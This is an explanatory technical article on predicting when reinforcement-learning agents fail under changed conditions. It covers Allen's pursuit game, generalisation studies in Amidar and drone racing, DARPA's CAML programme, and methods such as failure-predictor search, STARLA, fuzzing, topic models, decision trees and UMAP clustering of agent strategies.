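# Predicting when reinforcement-learning agents will fail in conditions they were not trained on

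## Trained agents, changed conditions and the meaning of competency

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward that depends on how things turn out, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Researchers have used this method to train agents that play video games, race drones and control robots, in some cases better than people do. Such an agent can also fail abruptly when its situation changes, such as the light, the layout of a course, the speed of an opponent or the grip of a floor. These failures tend to be surprising because the agent may have performed excellently until then.

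Failure prediction is the attempt to foresee these breakdowns early enough to act on them. It relies on tests before the agent is used, measurements that engineers take while it runs, and an operator who supervises the agent and can stop it, redirect it or take over.

### A pursuer learning to catch a target

*Towards Trust and Transparency in Deep Learning Systems through Behavior Introspection* (Allen, 2021) describes a simulated pursuit game small enough to show every part of the method. On a flat plane, a pursuer with a top speed of 2 metres per second tries to get within 50 metres of a target that may move at up to 8 metres per second. The target holds a nearly steady course and does not try to escape. Once a second, the pursuer receives an observation of 18 numbers. Four are estimates of the target's position and velocity, ten describe the uncertainty in those estimates, and four give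 the pursuer's own position and velocity. The pursuer's action consists of two numbers, a change of heading and an acceleration.

The environment then moves forward by one second and returns a reward. Allen set the reward at each step to minus the distance between the agent and the target, so it rises as the agent closes in. A capture earns 1,500 points minus the number of seconds it took. The agent loses 1,500 points if the target gets more than 1,200 metres away or if the 500-second time limit runs out. One game from start to finish is called a run.

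The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. Here it is a neural network that takes in the 18 numbers of the observation, passes them through a layer of 400 units and another of 300, and outputs the two numbers of the action. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up and applies a simple function to the sum to produce its activation. Counting the two outputs, the network produces 702 activations for every second of play, which Allen later used to describe how the pursuer chases.

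Training adjusts the weights, and for that it needs some way to tell a good action from a bad one. The immediate reward is a poor guide, since a turn that loses ground now may bring a capture a minute later. The value function fills the gap. It gives the total future reward that the agent can expect from a state *s* if it keeps to its policy:

*V*(*s*) = E[*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …]

The *r* terms are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over all possible outcomes, and γ is the discount factor. Allen set γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 seconds away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

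Nobody knows the true values in advance, so a second network, the critic, learns to estimate them. After each step, its estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s* moves towards *r* + γ*Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *s*′ is the next state and *a*′ is the action the policy would pick there. Training also adjusts the policy's weights to favour actions with higher estimates. The two networks improve together over 30,000 training runs from random starting positions, but training does not directly correct the critic's estimates for situations that never occur in those runs.

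### What can change between training and use

Distribution shift is any difference between the situations an agent met in training and those it meets in use. The term covers several distinct problems.

The agent may reach an unfamiliar state, unlike anything in its training data. For the pursuer, that could be a target moving at 15 metres per second. Sometimes only the appearance is new, as when a camera films a familiar road at dusk.

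A change in dynamics, by contrast, alters the rules that link actions to consequences. Suppose damage halves the pursuer's turning rate. Its observations may look ordinary even though every turn is too wide. Inspecting a single observation would not reveal the fault, because it shows only in what happens after the agent acts.

Conditions can also combine familiar elements in new ways. For example, a pursuer might have encountered fast targets and very noisy measurements in training, but never both at once.

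These categories overlap, and where a case falls depends partly on how the agent's inputs describe the world. In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) trained two world models (learned simulators that predict the next state from the current state and action) in one room of a four-room grid and tested them in the other three, where the rules of movement were the same. Prediction error rose in the new rooms when the input gave the agent's position as map coordinates, but stayed much more stable when it gave distances to nearby obstacles. Allen's pursuer receives its own position and the target's as separate coordinates, so moving the whole game ten kilometres east would give it unfamiliar numbers even though the right action would be the same.

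### Small changes in Amidar

In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) made an early and careful measurement of the problem using Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player earns points by travelling along each line segment of a grid for the first time while avoiding five enemies. The team rebuilt the game so they could edit its contents, then trained agents with a deep Q-network, a state-of-the-art method at the time, which estimates the value of every available move and picks the move with the highest estimate.

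They sorted game states by whether and how an agent could reach them. On-policy states are the ones the agent normally visits. Off-policy states are reachable, but the agent's own policy does not lead to them. The team produced these by handing the agent a game that a person or a different agent had begun, or by forcing 10 or 20 random moves partway through. Unreachable states are sensible positions that can never arise in the original game. To create them, the team removed one to four enemies, shifted one enemy along its track, added a line segment, marked up to four segments as already filled, or changed the player's starting position.

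In one example, filling in a single segment before play began cut the reward by a factor of about ten, even though this change, if anything, brings the player closer to finishing the level. Filling in segments and randomizing the starting place hurt performance the most. In those games the agent mostly stood still, and it often had not covered a single segment when the run ended.

To check whether the altered games were simply harder, the team trained fresh agents on each alteration. Those agents earned 77% of the ordinary score with filled segments and 90% with random starts, so good play was possible in both cases and the original agent failed to find it. In the enemy-removal test, even a specially trained agent reached only 14%, so a low score there is weak evidence about generalisation. Amidar is also easier to memorise than most tasks, since each game opens from the same position and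 the enemies follow a fixed timetable.

Beginning every training run with 50 random moves varied the agents' experience, and these agents earned nearly twice the baseline agent's reward in all the unreachable states. Longer training did not help, and slightly reduced performance in the altered games.

### How agents fare in more recent tests

The agents of 2025 and 2026 have improved, but unevenly. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) provides the most controlled evidence on changes in appearance alone. The team built a running-and-jumping game in which they could change the look of the screen while keeping the physics and the reward fixed. They trained a standard agent under one look and tested it under another, across 34 such pairs. The average success rate fell from 0.83 to 0.11 with colour and image filters, from 0.82 to 0.16 with lighting effects, and from 0.90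 to 0.42 with new backgrounds. Even these figures overstate the agents' performance, because the team recorded the best result each one reached at any point in training.

The filters reduced the distance travelled by only about 12%. The agents kept running but failed to finish, and a score that mainly rewards forward motion can hide that failure. The variety of training mattered greatly here too. Agents trained on a plain black background lost 99% of their success when tested with visual noise, whereas agents trained on three background images lost none with a new one. Methods designed for visual change can do better than the standard agent. On a set of simulated robot tasks, *VIGOR* (2026) reports that most existing methods fell to near zero under the harder visual changes, while its own method kept the highest scores at every level of difficulty.

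Changes to a game's rules cause agents at least as much trouble, even when they make the game easier. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) altered Atari games to make them simpler or keep them about as hard, for instance by stopping all the traffic in a game about crossing a road. Some changes affected only colours. About 130 people practised the original games for 10 to 15 minutes and then tried the variants, and their scores rose on 13 of 15 games. IMPALA, the most robust conventional agent, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15, although its average across a wider set of variants remained above the human expert level.

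Drone racing provides the clearest example of agents failing when familiar parts appear in a new order. In *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight*, Green, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a drone agent trained on one figure-of-eight track by adding a gate on the path it already flew, so the drone did not need to change course. It passed through the gate, lost stability and crashed. Another agent turned the wrong way at the first gate of a new track because its training track had turned that way.

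Drone-flying agents trained on a single track completed none of the unseen tracks, and the best earlier general method completed 2.4%. Green and colleagues raised the figure to 69.8% by continually generating new tracks for training, and their agent also flew four human-designed tracks on a real drone without a failure. The agent still fails on about three in ten unseen tracks in simulation, and the team has not yet characterised how it handles moving gates, new obstacles or tracks of a different family from those its generator produces. Before launching the drone, an operator would want to know which tracks it is likely to fail on.

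### Why the agent's own confidence is a poor warning

The agent itself is the obvious place to look for signs of coming failure. A critic already estimates future reward, and many networks assign a probability to each action they choose. If these values fell whenever failure was near, predicting it would take little extra work.

Witty and colleagues compared an Amidar agent's estimate of each state's value with the reward it then collected. In ordinary play the errors were small and roughly balanced between overestimates and underestimates. In off-policy and unreachable states the agent always overestimated, and it did so most where it played worst. This is probably because its estimates stayed close to the values of similar training states while the reward it earned dropped sharply.

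This happens because training corrects the critic's estimates only where there are data, and everywhere else the network extrapolates. Allen makes the same complaint about machine-learning systems in general, that their confidence scores reflect the training data and often do not correspond to real probabilities. Adjusting the scores to match the success rate seen in training does not solve the problem, because the adjustment relies on the same data.

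An agent's stated confidence cannot be relied on to drop by itself when it should, but the network's internals can still help predict failure. The same Amidar study measured how far the activations in each altered state were from those in training, and the agent did worst in the states that were furthest away. Detectors of unfamiliar conditions use this kind of distance.

### Performance and strategy together

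Allen defines competency as an agent's performance and strategy under stated conditions. Performance is how well a run turns out, measured by success or points, and strategy is the agent's general way of doing the task. The conditions must be stated because an agent that is competent in daylight may fail after dark. A statement of the pursuer's competency might be that it has a 90% chance of capturing its target with an L-shaped manoeuvre, in which it approaches at right angles to the target's course and then turns towards the target.

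Allen argues that the manoeuvre is worth adding, even though the operator mostly cares about the capture, because a high expected success rate deserves less trust if the strategy behind it looks random. The operator cannot predict what an erratic agent will do next, and so cannot easily tell a run that is going wrong from a normal one.

A strategy can also be steady but work only in the training conditions. The standard example is Pong, the Atari game of table tennis. The computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's height indicates the ball's height, and agents trained on the game learned to rely on the opponent's paddle. Maps of which parts of the screen influenced the agent highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible. Blüml and colleagues describe a variant that freezes the opponent whenever the ball is heading for the agent. People have no trouble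 with this variant, but the agents play worse. No one could have told from the agents' scores on the original game whether they were tracking the ball or the opponent.

Knowing an agent's strategy helps predict its failures because no one can test every condition, and the strategy suggests which untested ones are dangerous. An engineer who knows that the agent tracks the other paddle, for example, will think of testing it against a frozen one. If performance had been measured under every condition that matters, knowing the strategy would add nothing to the forecast. How much it helps in practice depends on whether anyone can identify the strategy reliably, and the misleading maps show that this is harder than it sounds.

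### The DARPA programme

The pairing of performance with strategy comes from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military. DARPA announced its Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) programme on 31 January 2019. In DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), the programme's manager, Jiangying Zhou, asked, "Under what conditions do you let the machine do its job?"

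Zhou gives the example of a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One distinguishes people from objects with 90% accuracy and has done so more than 1,000 times. The other is 99% accurate but has done the task fewer than 100 times. The evidence favors the second car more than the example suggests, because even with one error in 100 tries, its 95% confidence interval reaches down only to about 94.5%, well above the first car's 90%. The better reason to hesitate over the second car is that fewer than 100 outings may have included only a few kinds of rain.

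The call for proposals reproduced in DARPA's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)* divided the work into four areas. The first was to give learning systems a memory of the conditions they had encountered. The second was to summarise their behaviour as strategies and the factors that govern them, such as a rule that a car drives slowly on dirt roads, which was DARPA's example. The third was to combine these memories and summaries into "competency statements" that a person could understand, covering both strategy and expected performance. The fourth was to demonstrate the results on military platforms.

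Four companies won contracts totalling $20.9 million in September and October 2019. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence* lists $6 million for Raytheon BBN, $5.4 million for Teledyne Scientific & Imaging, $4.9 million for BAE Systems and $4.7 million for SRI International. The plan was three years of research and a year of demonstrations. Allen led the BAE Systems project, which produced the pursuit game. By March 2023 Lael Rudd was running the programme, according to DOT&E's *CAML* (2023), a synopsis on the website of the Pentagon's operational test office. DARPA's *CAML* now lists the programme as complete.

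DARPA intended the results to help commanders choose between machines, decide how much autonomy to allow, and adapt a machine's behaviour to the conditions. The planned evaluation was narrower. Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks proposals for CAML program* reported that it would test whether a machine's statements about its competency were accurate, not how people perceived that competency. A system could therefore pass even if its operator learned nothing from those statements.

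Preventing a trained agent's failure takes three steps. The first is offline analysis, the study of recorded runs before the agent goes into use. According to *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026), current practice still consists of running agents in many unseen environments and counting successes. Next, at run time, a program must use those records and the present conditions to predict the outcome of the current run. Finally, the operator decides whether to intervene. In the pursuit game, the operator must learn of a likely miss early enough to call off the chase and save fuel.

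## Mapping performance over conditions before deployment

The simplest way to learn where an agent fails is to run it many times and record the conditions and outcome of each run in a table. An operator who knows the present conditions can then look up how often the agent succeeded in similar ones.

### The pursuit game's capture rates

Allen made such a map for the pursuer from 5,000 test games. Each game started with the pursuer and the target at random points in a square 1,200 metres wide, and with a random top speed for the target between 0 and 8 metres per second. Allen then worked out how captures varied with the starting distance, the starting angle between pursuer and target, and the target's top speed.

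Some of these games are easy and others may be impossible, so the pursuer's score has to be compared with a baseline. Allen used a hand-written rule that steers straight at the target's current position at constant speed. The trained pursuer made more than twice as many captures as the rule did, and its advantage widened as the targets got faster. It even caught targets that could outrun it, which requires some anticipation of where the target is going. The advantage was clear at starting distances from about 200 metres and shrank again at around 900. When the pursuer began ahead of the target, the rule did about as well as the trained agent, presumably because the target was already moving toward the pursuer.

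Allen also trained two pursuers for 10,000 games each, one with the full 18-number observation and one with only the estimated positions of the two players. The first captured 1,011 targets in 5,000 games and the second captured 252. Allen attributes the difference to the information about uncertainty. But the shorter observation also leaves out the velocities, and a pursuer would struggle without its target's velocity even if it had the information about uncertainty.

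Tables that show one condition at a time can mislead, because whether an agent can catch a distant target may also depend on the target's speed. Allen therefore drew a heat map with starting distance on one axis and target speed on the other, in which colour shows the share of games won. The agent often caught slow targets that started close by, and won less often as distance and speed increased. Allen suggests consulting this map before a chase to decide whether to wait for a better target.

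### How far to trust a cell

Two cells of the heat map, in the eleventh and twelfth distance bands, show capture rates of 40% and 60%, although captures should be rare at those distances. Allen attributes both rates to small samples. Each cell holds only five games, and the pursuer won two in one cell and three in the other.

Three wins in five games are compatible with a wide range of true capture rates. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion, runs from roughly 23% to 88%. If the true rate were 20%, about 6% of five-game cells would still show three or more captures, so a map with 100 such cells would contain about six that look strong only by chance.

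Narrowing the interval to plus or minus five percentage points takes about 385 games per cell when the true rate is near 50%, so Allen's 5,000 games would be enough for about 13 cells. The number of cells multiplies with every added condition. Ten bands for each of three conditions make 1,000 cells, with an average of five games in each, and a fourth condition would leave most cells empty. Random placement also spreads the games unevenly, because two random points in a square are seldom very far apart. An engineer can avoid this unevenness by assigning a fixed number of games to every cell.

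A cell with no observed failures needs the same caution. If the agent fails with probability *p* in each run, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So *n* clean runs rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/*n*. After 300 clean runs, for example, the agent may still fail in about 1 of every 100 runs.

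### Looking for rare failures

Under this rule, showing that a good agent is reliable takes a very large number of test runs. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tested a simulated humanoid robot that had learned to stand. It fell in only about one run in 110,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fall, they would have needed over 300,000 random runs, more than they used to train the robot. An engineer who tested it with fewer runs could easily have seen no falls and concluded that it never fell.

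The DeepMind team searched for failures instead, using a failure predictor, a network that takes the starting condition of a run and estimates the probability that the agent will fail from there. The network needs examples of failure to learn from, but the finished agent rarely fails. The team therefore trained it on runs from earlier versions of the agent, which fail far more often, and included the stage of training as an input to account for the agent's improvement. Training had already produced these data, so the team didn't need extra runs to collect them.

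To find a failure, the method draws a batch of starting conditions at random, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats with a fresh batch until the agent fails. In the median case, the humanoid fell after 33 runs, compared with 110,000 under random testing. In a driving simulator, where the starting condition was the shape of the track and any collision with a wall counted as a failure, the search took 5 runs instead of 1,000. The time saved is proportionally smaller because the predictor takes time to train, but the humanoid search still took about 76 minutes instead of 77 hours. Rerunning the starts from which the agent failed during training takes less computation. This also often beat random testing, but an agent may have learned to handle those starts and still fail from others.

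Failures found this way cannot go straight into a performance map, because the search deliberately picks dangerous starts far more often than they would normally occur. Uesato and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling, which counts each failure in proportion to how common its starting condition really is:

*p̂* = (1/*n*) Σ *w*(*x*ᵢ) *c*ᵢ, where *w*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*)

Here *p̂* is the estimated failure rate over *n* runs, and *c*ᵢ is 1 if run *i* failed and 0 if it did not. The weight *w* is the starting condition's ordinary probability, *p*(*x*), divided by its probability of being picked in the test, *q*(*x*). The team shows that the estimate varies least when the test scales each start's ordinary probability in proportion to the square root of its failure probability. If one start has a predicted risk of 4% and another of 1%, the square roots are 0.2 and 0.1, so the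 test scales up the first start's probability twice as much as the second's, and a failure there counts half as much.

With this correction, the team needed 15,000 runs to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three at 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 for random testing. In the driving simulator, it needed 750 runs instead of 11,000. The method also helps to choose between agents. Of 50 versions of the humanoid, 36 had not failed by the end of random testing, so the team could not use those results to choose among them. Using guided tests, it found a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing would have selected.

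The estimate is right on average as long as every start from which the agent can fail has some chance of being tested. But if the predictor underrates some dangerous starts, an estimate from a limited number of runs will often be too low. This is most likely when the finished agent fails in ways its earlier versions did not. The team also searched only the range of starts used in training, so the failure rate applies only to that mix of conditions. For example, the humanoid's rate of one fall in 110,000 on the training floor can't be used to predict how often it would fall on ice.

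### Building harder tests

Software engineers have long used search programs to find inputs that break their software, and several groups have adapted these programs to test agents. *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning* (Tappler et al., 2022) applies the method to the platform game Super Mario Bros. The search program first looks for any route to the end of the level, trying one action after another and backing up whenever Mario dies. The points on the route where it had to back up are boundary states, in which the player is still safe but one wrong move leads to certain loss. The test then starts the trained agent at or near a boundary state and lets it play. The team avoids starting the agent in a position that is already lost, since no policy could survive from there.

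The program also varies the successful route to produce many others, starts the agent at points along them, and compares its average score with the scores achieved on those routes. This puts the agent in off-policy states like those in which the Amidar agents did poorly.

STARLA uses a genetic algorithm to search for new failures, starting from recorded runs of the agent. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) introduced the method, and Zolfagharian (2024) describes it in full in *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*. The algorithm favours the runs that seem closest to failure, and combines and alters them over several generations. A run counts as close to failure if its total reward is low, a failure predictor gives it a high risk, or the agent only narrowly preferred its chosen actions to the alternatives.

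Combining two runs makes sense only where they pass through similar states. STARLA treats two states as equivalent if the agent's value estimates for every action fall into the same intervals of width *d*. Suppose *d* is 1 and the agent values its two actions at 10.2 and 7.6 in one state, and at 10.9 and 7.1 in another. Both pairs round up to 11 and 8, so STARLA can join the beginning of one run to the end of the other at these states. It also makes small changes to single states and reruns the agent from the changed state.

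Zolfagharian tested the method on two standard tasks. In Cart-Pole, the agent moves a cart along a track to balance a pole, and fails if the cart runs off the track. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car must rock its way up a hill, and fails if it leaves by the wrong side. The failure predictor receives only a list of the groups of equivalent states that a run passed through, so its accuracy depends heavily on the width of the intervals. In Cart-Pole, the finest setting divided about 250,000 distinct states into 195,073 groups, and the predictor classified 63% of runs correctly. Accuracy was 97% with 1,035 groups and 77% with four.

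A spliced run may be impossible in the real game, so STARLA replays its final candidates. For the same number of executed runs, STARLA found an average of 2,367 failures in Cart-Pole, compared with 1,789 for random testing, and 466 in Mountain Car, compared with 390. When Zolfagharian also counted the random runs that STARLA starts from, its lead fell from 32% to 25% in Cart-Pole and from about 20% to 11% in Mountain Car.

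However, the agents were weak. The Cart-Pole agent failed in about a third of its runs under random testing, partly because its reward did not penalise leaving the track, so the comparison is poor evidence about agents that seldom fail. The replay is also lenient. If the agent departs from the planned run, STARLA replaces its observation with the planned state, and discards the run only if the agent still chooses a different action. Zolfagharian argues that this substitution simulates noisy sensors, and the substituted states were mostly close to the real ones, but some of the failures may never occur without it.

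In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) explain that reward is a poor guide to finding failures once an agent is good. Every successful run in Cart-Pole earns the same reward, so a search that follows reward cannot distinguish a run that nearly failed from an easy success. Their method, Prior Random Testing, uses an engineer's knowledge of what makes the task hard, such as a high starting speed for the cart or more vehicles on a road. It tries the hardest settings first, then places each new test as far as possible from the nearest earlier one. If a condition runs from 0 to 1 and tests have covered 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the next test is at 1, which is 0.3 from its nearest neighbour. The following test is at 0.5, which is 0.2 from the tests on either side.

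This took less than half as much testing as random testing. Spreading the tests out guards against a wrong guess about difficulty, since an agent can pass a hard task and fail an easier one. The Amidar agents failed an easier version of their game, in which one segment of the grid was already filled in. Lin and colleagues found that some failures form solid blocks in the space of conditions, which the hardest-first rule finds quickly, while others are isolated points that only an even spread of tests is likely to hit.

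### How much the searches gain

The inventors of a search method usually test it themselves, often without comparing it with random testing. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compared five published fuzzing methods with random testing, giving each 12 hours on the same three tasks. Fuzzing methods generate many varied inputs in the hope that some will cause a failure. The team counted a failure only if a second, more reliable agent succeeded from the same start, which excludes starts from which no agent could succeed.

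Random testing came second in Mountain Car and in BipedalWalker, a task in which a two-legged robot crosses rough ground. In CARLA, a realistic driving simulator, it came fourth. The results for BipedalWalker show why it did so well:

| Method | Tests run in 12 hours | Failures found | Failures per 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 359,301 | 11,945 | 3.3 |
| Random testing | 444,764 | 8,026 | 1.8 |
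| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 | 5.6 |
| G-Model | 100,906 | 1,050 | 1.0 |
| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1,000 | 1.1 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 1.3 |

Random testing can run more tests because it doesn't take time to choose them. If computing time is the main limit, as in this comparison, that speed can make up for choosing tests less well. If every test ties up a real robot, the last column matters more, and there QDFuzz is about three times as productive per test as random testing. CARLA is so slow that every method ran only about 2,000 tests, so choosing them well began to matter. MDPFuzz found 291 failures there and random testing found 157, although MDPFuzz's results varied widely between repeats.

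Finding the same failure many times adds little to a map of where an agent fails. When Kang and colleagues grouped the CARLA failures by how the car behaved, all those from MDPFuzz fell into two groups, while the smaller number from random testing fell into about six. The failures found by different methods also had almost no starting points in common. Using several methods together should therefore reveal more failures, but the lack of overlap also suggests that each method, and perhaps all of them together, missed a great many.

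### Finding conditions without a human list

So far, a person has had to name the conditions, such as distance, speed or the roughness of the ground. If an agent works from a camera, nobody can list everything in the picture that might matter. Allen therefore uses a statistical model that sorts images by recurring patterns, and demonstrates it on a simulated ground robot instead of the pursuer. The robot's network judges from a camera image whether an obstacle blocks the way. It was trained on labelled examples, not by reinforcement learning.

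The model is a hierarchical Dirichlet process, which comes from text analysis. There, it groups words that tend to occur together into topics and describes each document as a mixture of topics. In Allen's version, the documents are images, and the words are small visual features, such as corners, that a standard program detects. Each feature is tagged with the part of the image it came from. A topic is then a set of features that tend to appear together, and each is a candidate condition. One image might be 60% topic 3, 30% topic 9 and 10% topic 16.

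Many clustering methods need to know the number of groups in advance, but a Dirichlet process lets the number grow with the data. The usual illustration is a restaurant with unlimited tables, where guests prefer busy tables but sometimes start a new one. For the *i*-th customer to arrive, the probabilities are:

P(join table *k*) = *n*ₖ / (α + *i* − 1)

P(start a new table) = α / (α + *i* − 1)

In these formulas, *n*ₖ is the number of people already at table *k*, and *i* − 1 is the number already in the restaurant. The engineer chooses the constant α, called the concentration, and a larger value produces more tables. Suppose ten customers sit at tables of 6, 3 and 1, and α is 2. The next customer joins the table of 6 with probability 6/12, the table of 3 with probability 3/12 and the table of 1 with probability 1/12, and starts a new table with probability 2/12.

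In the model, the customers are features and each table stands for a topic. Popularity alone would group features regardless of what they look like, so the model also multiplies each table's probability by how well its topic accounts for the new feature. If that feature makes up 1% of the topic at the table of 6 and 10% of the topic at the table of 3, the weights are 6 × 0.01 = 0.06 and 3 × 0.10 = 0.30, so the feature is five times as likely to join the smaller table.

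The word "hierarchical" refers to a second layer, which links the images. In the standard version each image is a separate restaurant, and every table serves one dish, its topic, from a menu that the whole chain shares. A new table chooses its dish by a similar rule. It favours dishes that are popular across the chain, and a second constant, γ, sets the chance of a dish that no restaurant has served before. In symbols:

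*G*₀ ~ DP(γ, *H*) and *G*ⱼ ~ DP(α, *G*₀)

DP is a Dirichlet process, *H* is the source of new topics, *G*₀ is the set of topics shared by all images, and *G*ⱼ is the mixture of topics in image *j*. Without the shared set, topic 3 in one image would be unrelated to topic 3 in another, and nobody could tabulate outcomes by topic.

After training, Allen freezes the topics so that they keep their meaning and describes each new image by the proportion of each topic in it. Other parts of the system use these proportions to measure how similar a scene is to earlier ones and to predict success.

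The topics come without names. A general image-recognition network labelled one of them "volcano"; that topic was prominent in a simulated lava landscape. A person also spent about four and a half hours tagging images with labels such as "dark" and "building close". Allen cautions that a topic need not match anything a person would recognise. He judged the quality of the topics mainly by eye. Successive camera frames had similar mixtures of topics, as expected, and night scenes had very different mixtures from most of the other nine simulated settings.

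A more serious weakness is that the model groups features that occur together, whether or not they affect the agent. New wallpaper could produce its own topic without affecting the robot, and a wet floor might produce none, even if it affects the robot, because it hardly changes the picture. Someone still has to compare the topics with the outcomes of runs to find out which ones matter.

### Turning records into readable conditions

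Decision trees make that comparison and express the result as readable rules. A tree splits the recorded runs in two by a single condition, such as whether the target started within 400 metres, and then splits each part again. Each split uses the condition that best separates successes from failures, often measured by Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of each outcome. For example, 100 games with 50 captures have an impurity of 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. If splitting by distance gives 50 near games with 40 captures and 50 far games with 10, each half has an impurity of 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32. The algorithm compares this drop of 0.18 with the drop from every other condition and uses the largest. Each path from the top of the tree to the bottom then gives a rule, such as "if the target is near and slow, it is usually captured".

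In *Explaining Conditions for Reinforcement Learning Behaviors from Real and Imagined Data*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2020) applied decision trees to an agent that crosses an eight-by-eight grid to reach a goal, collecting fuel on the way while an adversary chases it. A program turned each position into 132 features, including every location, the distances between them, and comparisons such as whether the agent or the adversary is closer to the goal. From the starting position alone, a tree predicted with 86.92% accuracy whether the agent would succeed.

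The balanced accuracy of Acharya and colleagues' tree, the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, was only 65.86%. Overall accuracy can be high just because one outcome is common. If an agent succeeds in 85 runs out of 100, a rule that always predicts success is 85% accurate, but its balanced accuracy is 50% because it misses every failure. If the tree recognised 95% of the successes, for instance, it would have caught only about 37% of the failures. Researchers who build a map to predict failure should report its balanced accuracy as well as its overall accuracy.

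Zolfagharian's trees, which sort runs into failures and successes by the groups of equivalent states each run passed through, look far better. In Cart-Pole, half of the trees had a precision of at least 98.75%, so almost every run they classed as a failure was one. Under one rule, a run fails if it includes two particular groups and avoids a third. Zolfagharian looked up the original states in these groups. In the first two, the cart is near the right edge with the pole leaning steeply to the right, so the agent can save the pole only by driving off the track. In the third, the cart is further from the edge and the pole is nearly upright, which leaves room to recover.

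The rule makes sense, but it is accurate partly because these trees use the whole run, including the moments just before the cart leaves the track, whereas Acharya and colleagues' tree has only the start. The failures in Zolfagharian's data also came from STARLA and the successes from random runs, so a tree may have learned to recognise spliced runs as well as dangerous ones. Splicing can also copy the same stretch of play into many runs, and some of these copies would then appear in both the training and the test data.

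### Conditions that no test varied

Each figure in a performance map is an average over the conditions the map doesn't record. Suppose a robot succeeds in 95% of its runs by day and 25% by night, and 90% of the test runs took place by day. If the testers didn't record whether it was day or night, the map shows a success rate of 88%, and an operator working at night would expect more than three times as many successes as the robot would achieve.

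Recording the light would solve that problem, but analysis cannot recover the effect of a condition that stayed the same in every test. Allen's target never tries to escape. The pursuer's sensors always have the same typical error, 3 degrees in angle and 50 metres in range, and it can always turn by up to 30 degrees a second. However many games are run under these conditions, the capture rates cannot establish how the pursuer would perform against an evasive target, or with a faulty sensor or damaged steering. An engineer can reason that a worse sensor is unlikely to help, but can only guess how many captures it would prevent.

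Testing more conditions narrows this gap but doesn't close it. Zolfagharian writes that no testing method can guarantee finding every safety violation, and so pairs STARLA with a run-time monitor for the agent.

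## Describing the strategy an agent uses

A performance map shows how often an agent succeeds under each condition, but not how it does the task. To see how the pursuer chases, Allen plotted its first 17 captures and sorted the paths by eye. The paths included the L-shaped manoeuvre, direct runs to the target's future position, runs alongside the target that ended with a turn towards it, and sweeping arcs. In another type, labelled "unsure", the pursuer seemed to improvise. Some paths fitted none of these types.

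All 17 games ended in a capture, so they don't show how the pursuer loses, and sorting thousands of games by hand would take too long. Allen therefore built a procedure that groups games automatically.

### From activations to thirteen strategies

The procedure starts with the 702 activations that the policy network produces every second, which add up to 351,000 over a full 500-second game. A program called UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) then reduces each game's activations to two numbers, so that each game becomes a point on a flat map.

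UMAP tries to keep similar games close together. It first finds each game's nearest neighbours, 100 of them in Allen's setting, and links the game to each neighbour with a weight:

*w* = exp(−max(0, *d* − ρ) / σ)

Here *d* is the distance between the two games' activations and ρ is the distance to the nearest neighbour, so the closest game always gets a weight of 1. σ, which UMAP sets separately for each game, controls how quickly the weight falls as distance increases. If the nearest neighbour is at distance 10 and σ is 5, a game at distance 15 gets a weight of exp(−1), or about 0.37. UMAP then moves the points around the map until their closeness matches these weights as well as possible. The two coordinates matter only because they set the relative distances between points.

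Next, *k*-means clustering divides the map into groups. It places *k* centres, assigns each game to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average position of its games. It repeats these last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Allen used 13 groups, called each one a strategy, then looked at the paths in each group and named the groups where possible. Strategy 3 became "head-on approaches" and Strategy 9 "L-shaped maneuvers", while Strategy 12 consisted of long chases without a capture.

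Allen also ran UMAP on the pursuer's actions alone, which come to 1,000 numbers for a full game. Captures, time-outs, and escapes (games in which the target got too far away) overlapped on the resulting map, whereas they formed visibly separate regions on the map made from activations. Allen concluded that the activations contain more information about performance than the actions do, even though only the actions affect the game.

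That conclusion rests on a visual comparison of two plots, and the difference between them may have a simple explanation. The policy network has no memory, so its activations depend only on the current observation, which includes the estimated positions of both players. A map of activations therefore also reflects the distance to the target, which decides the game. A fairer comparison would run UMAP on the 18-number observations. If that map separated the outcomes equally well, the activations would add no information beyond the players' positions.

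### Testing whether strategy predicts the outcome

Every game in Strategies 3, 9 and 10 ended in a capture, while other groups had mixed outcomes. Allen argues that anyone who knows the agent's strategy can therefore estimate its chance of success.

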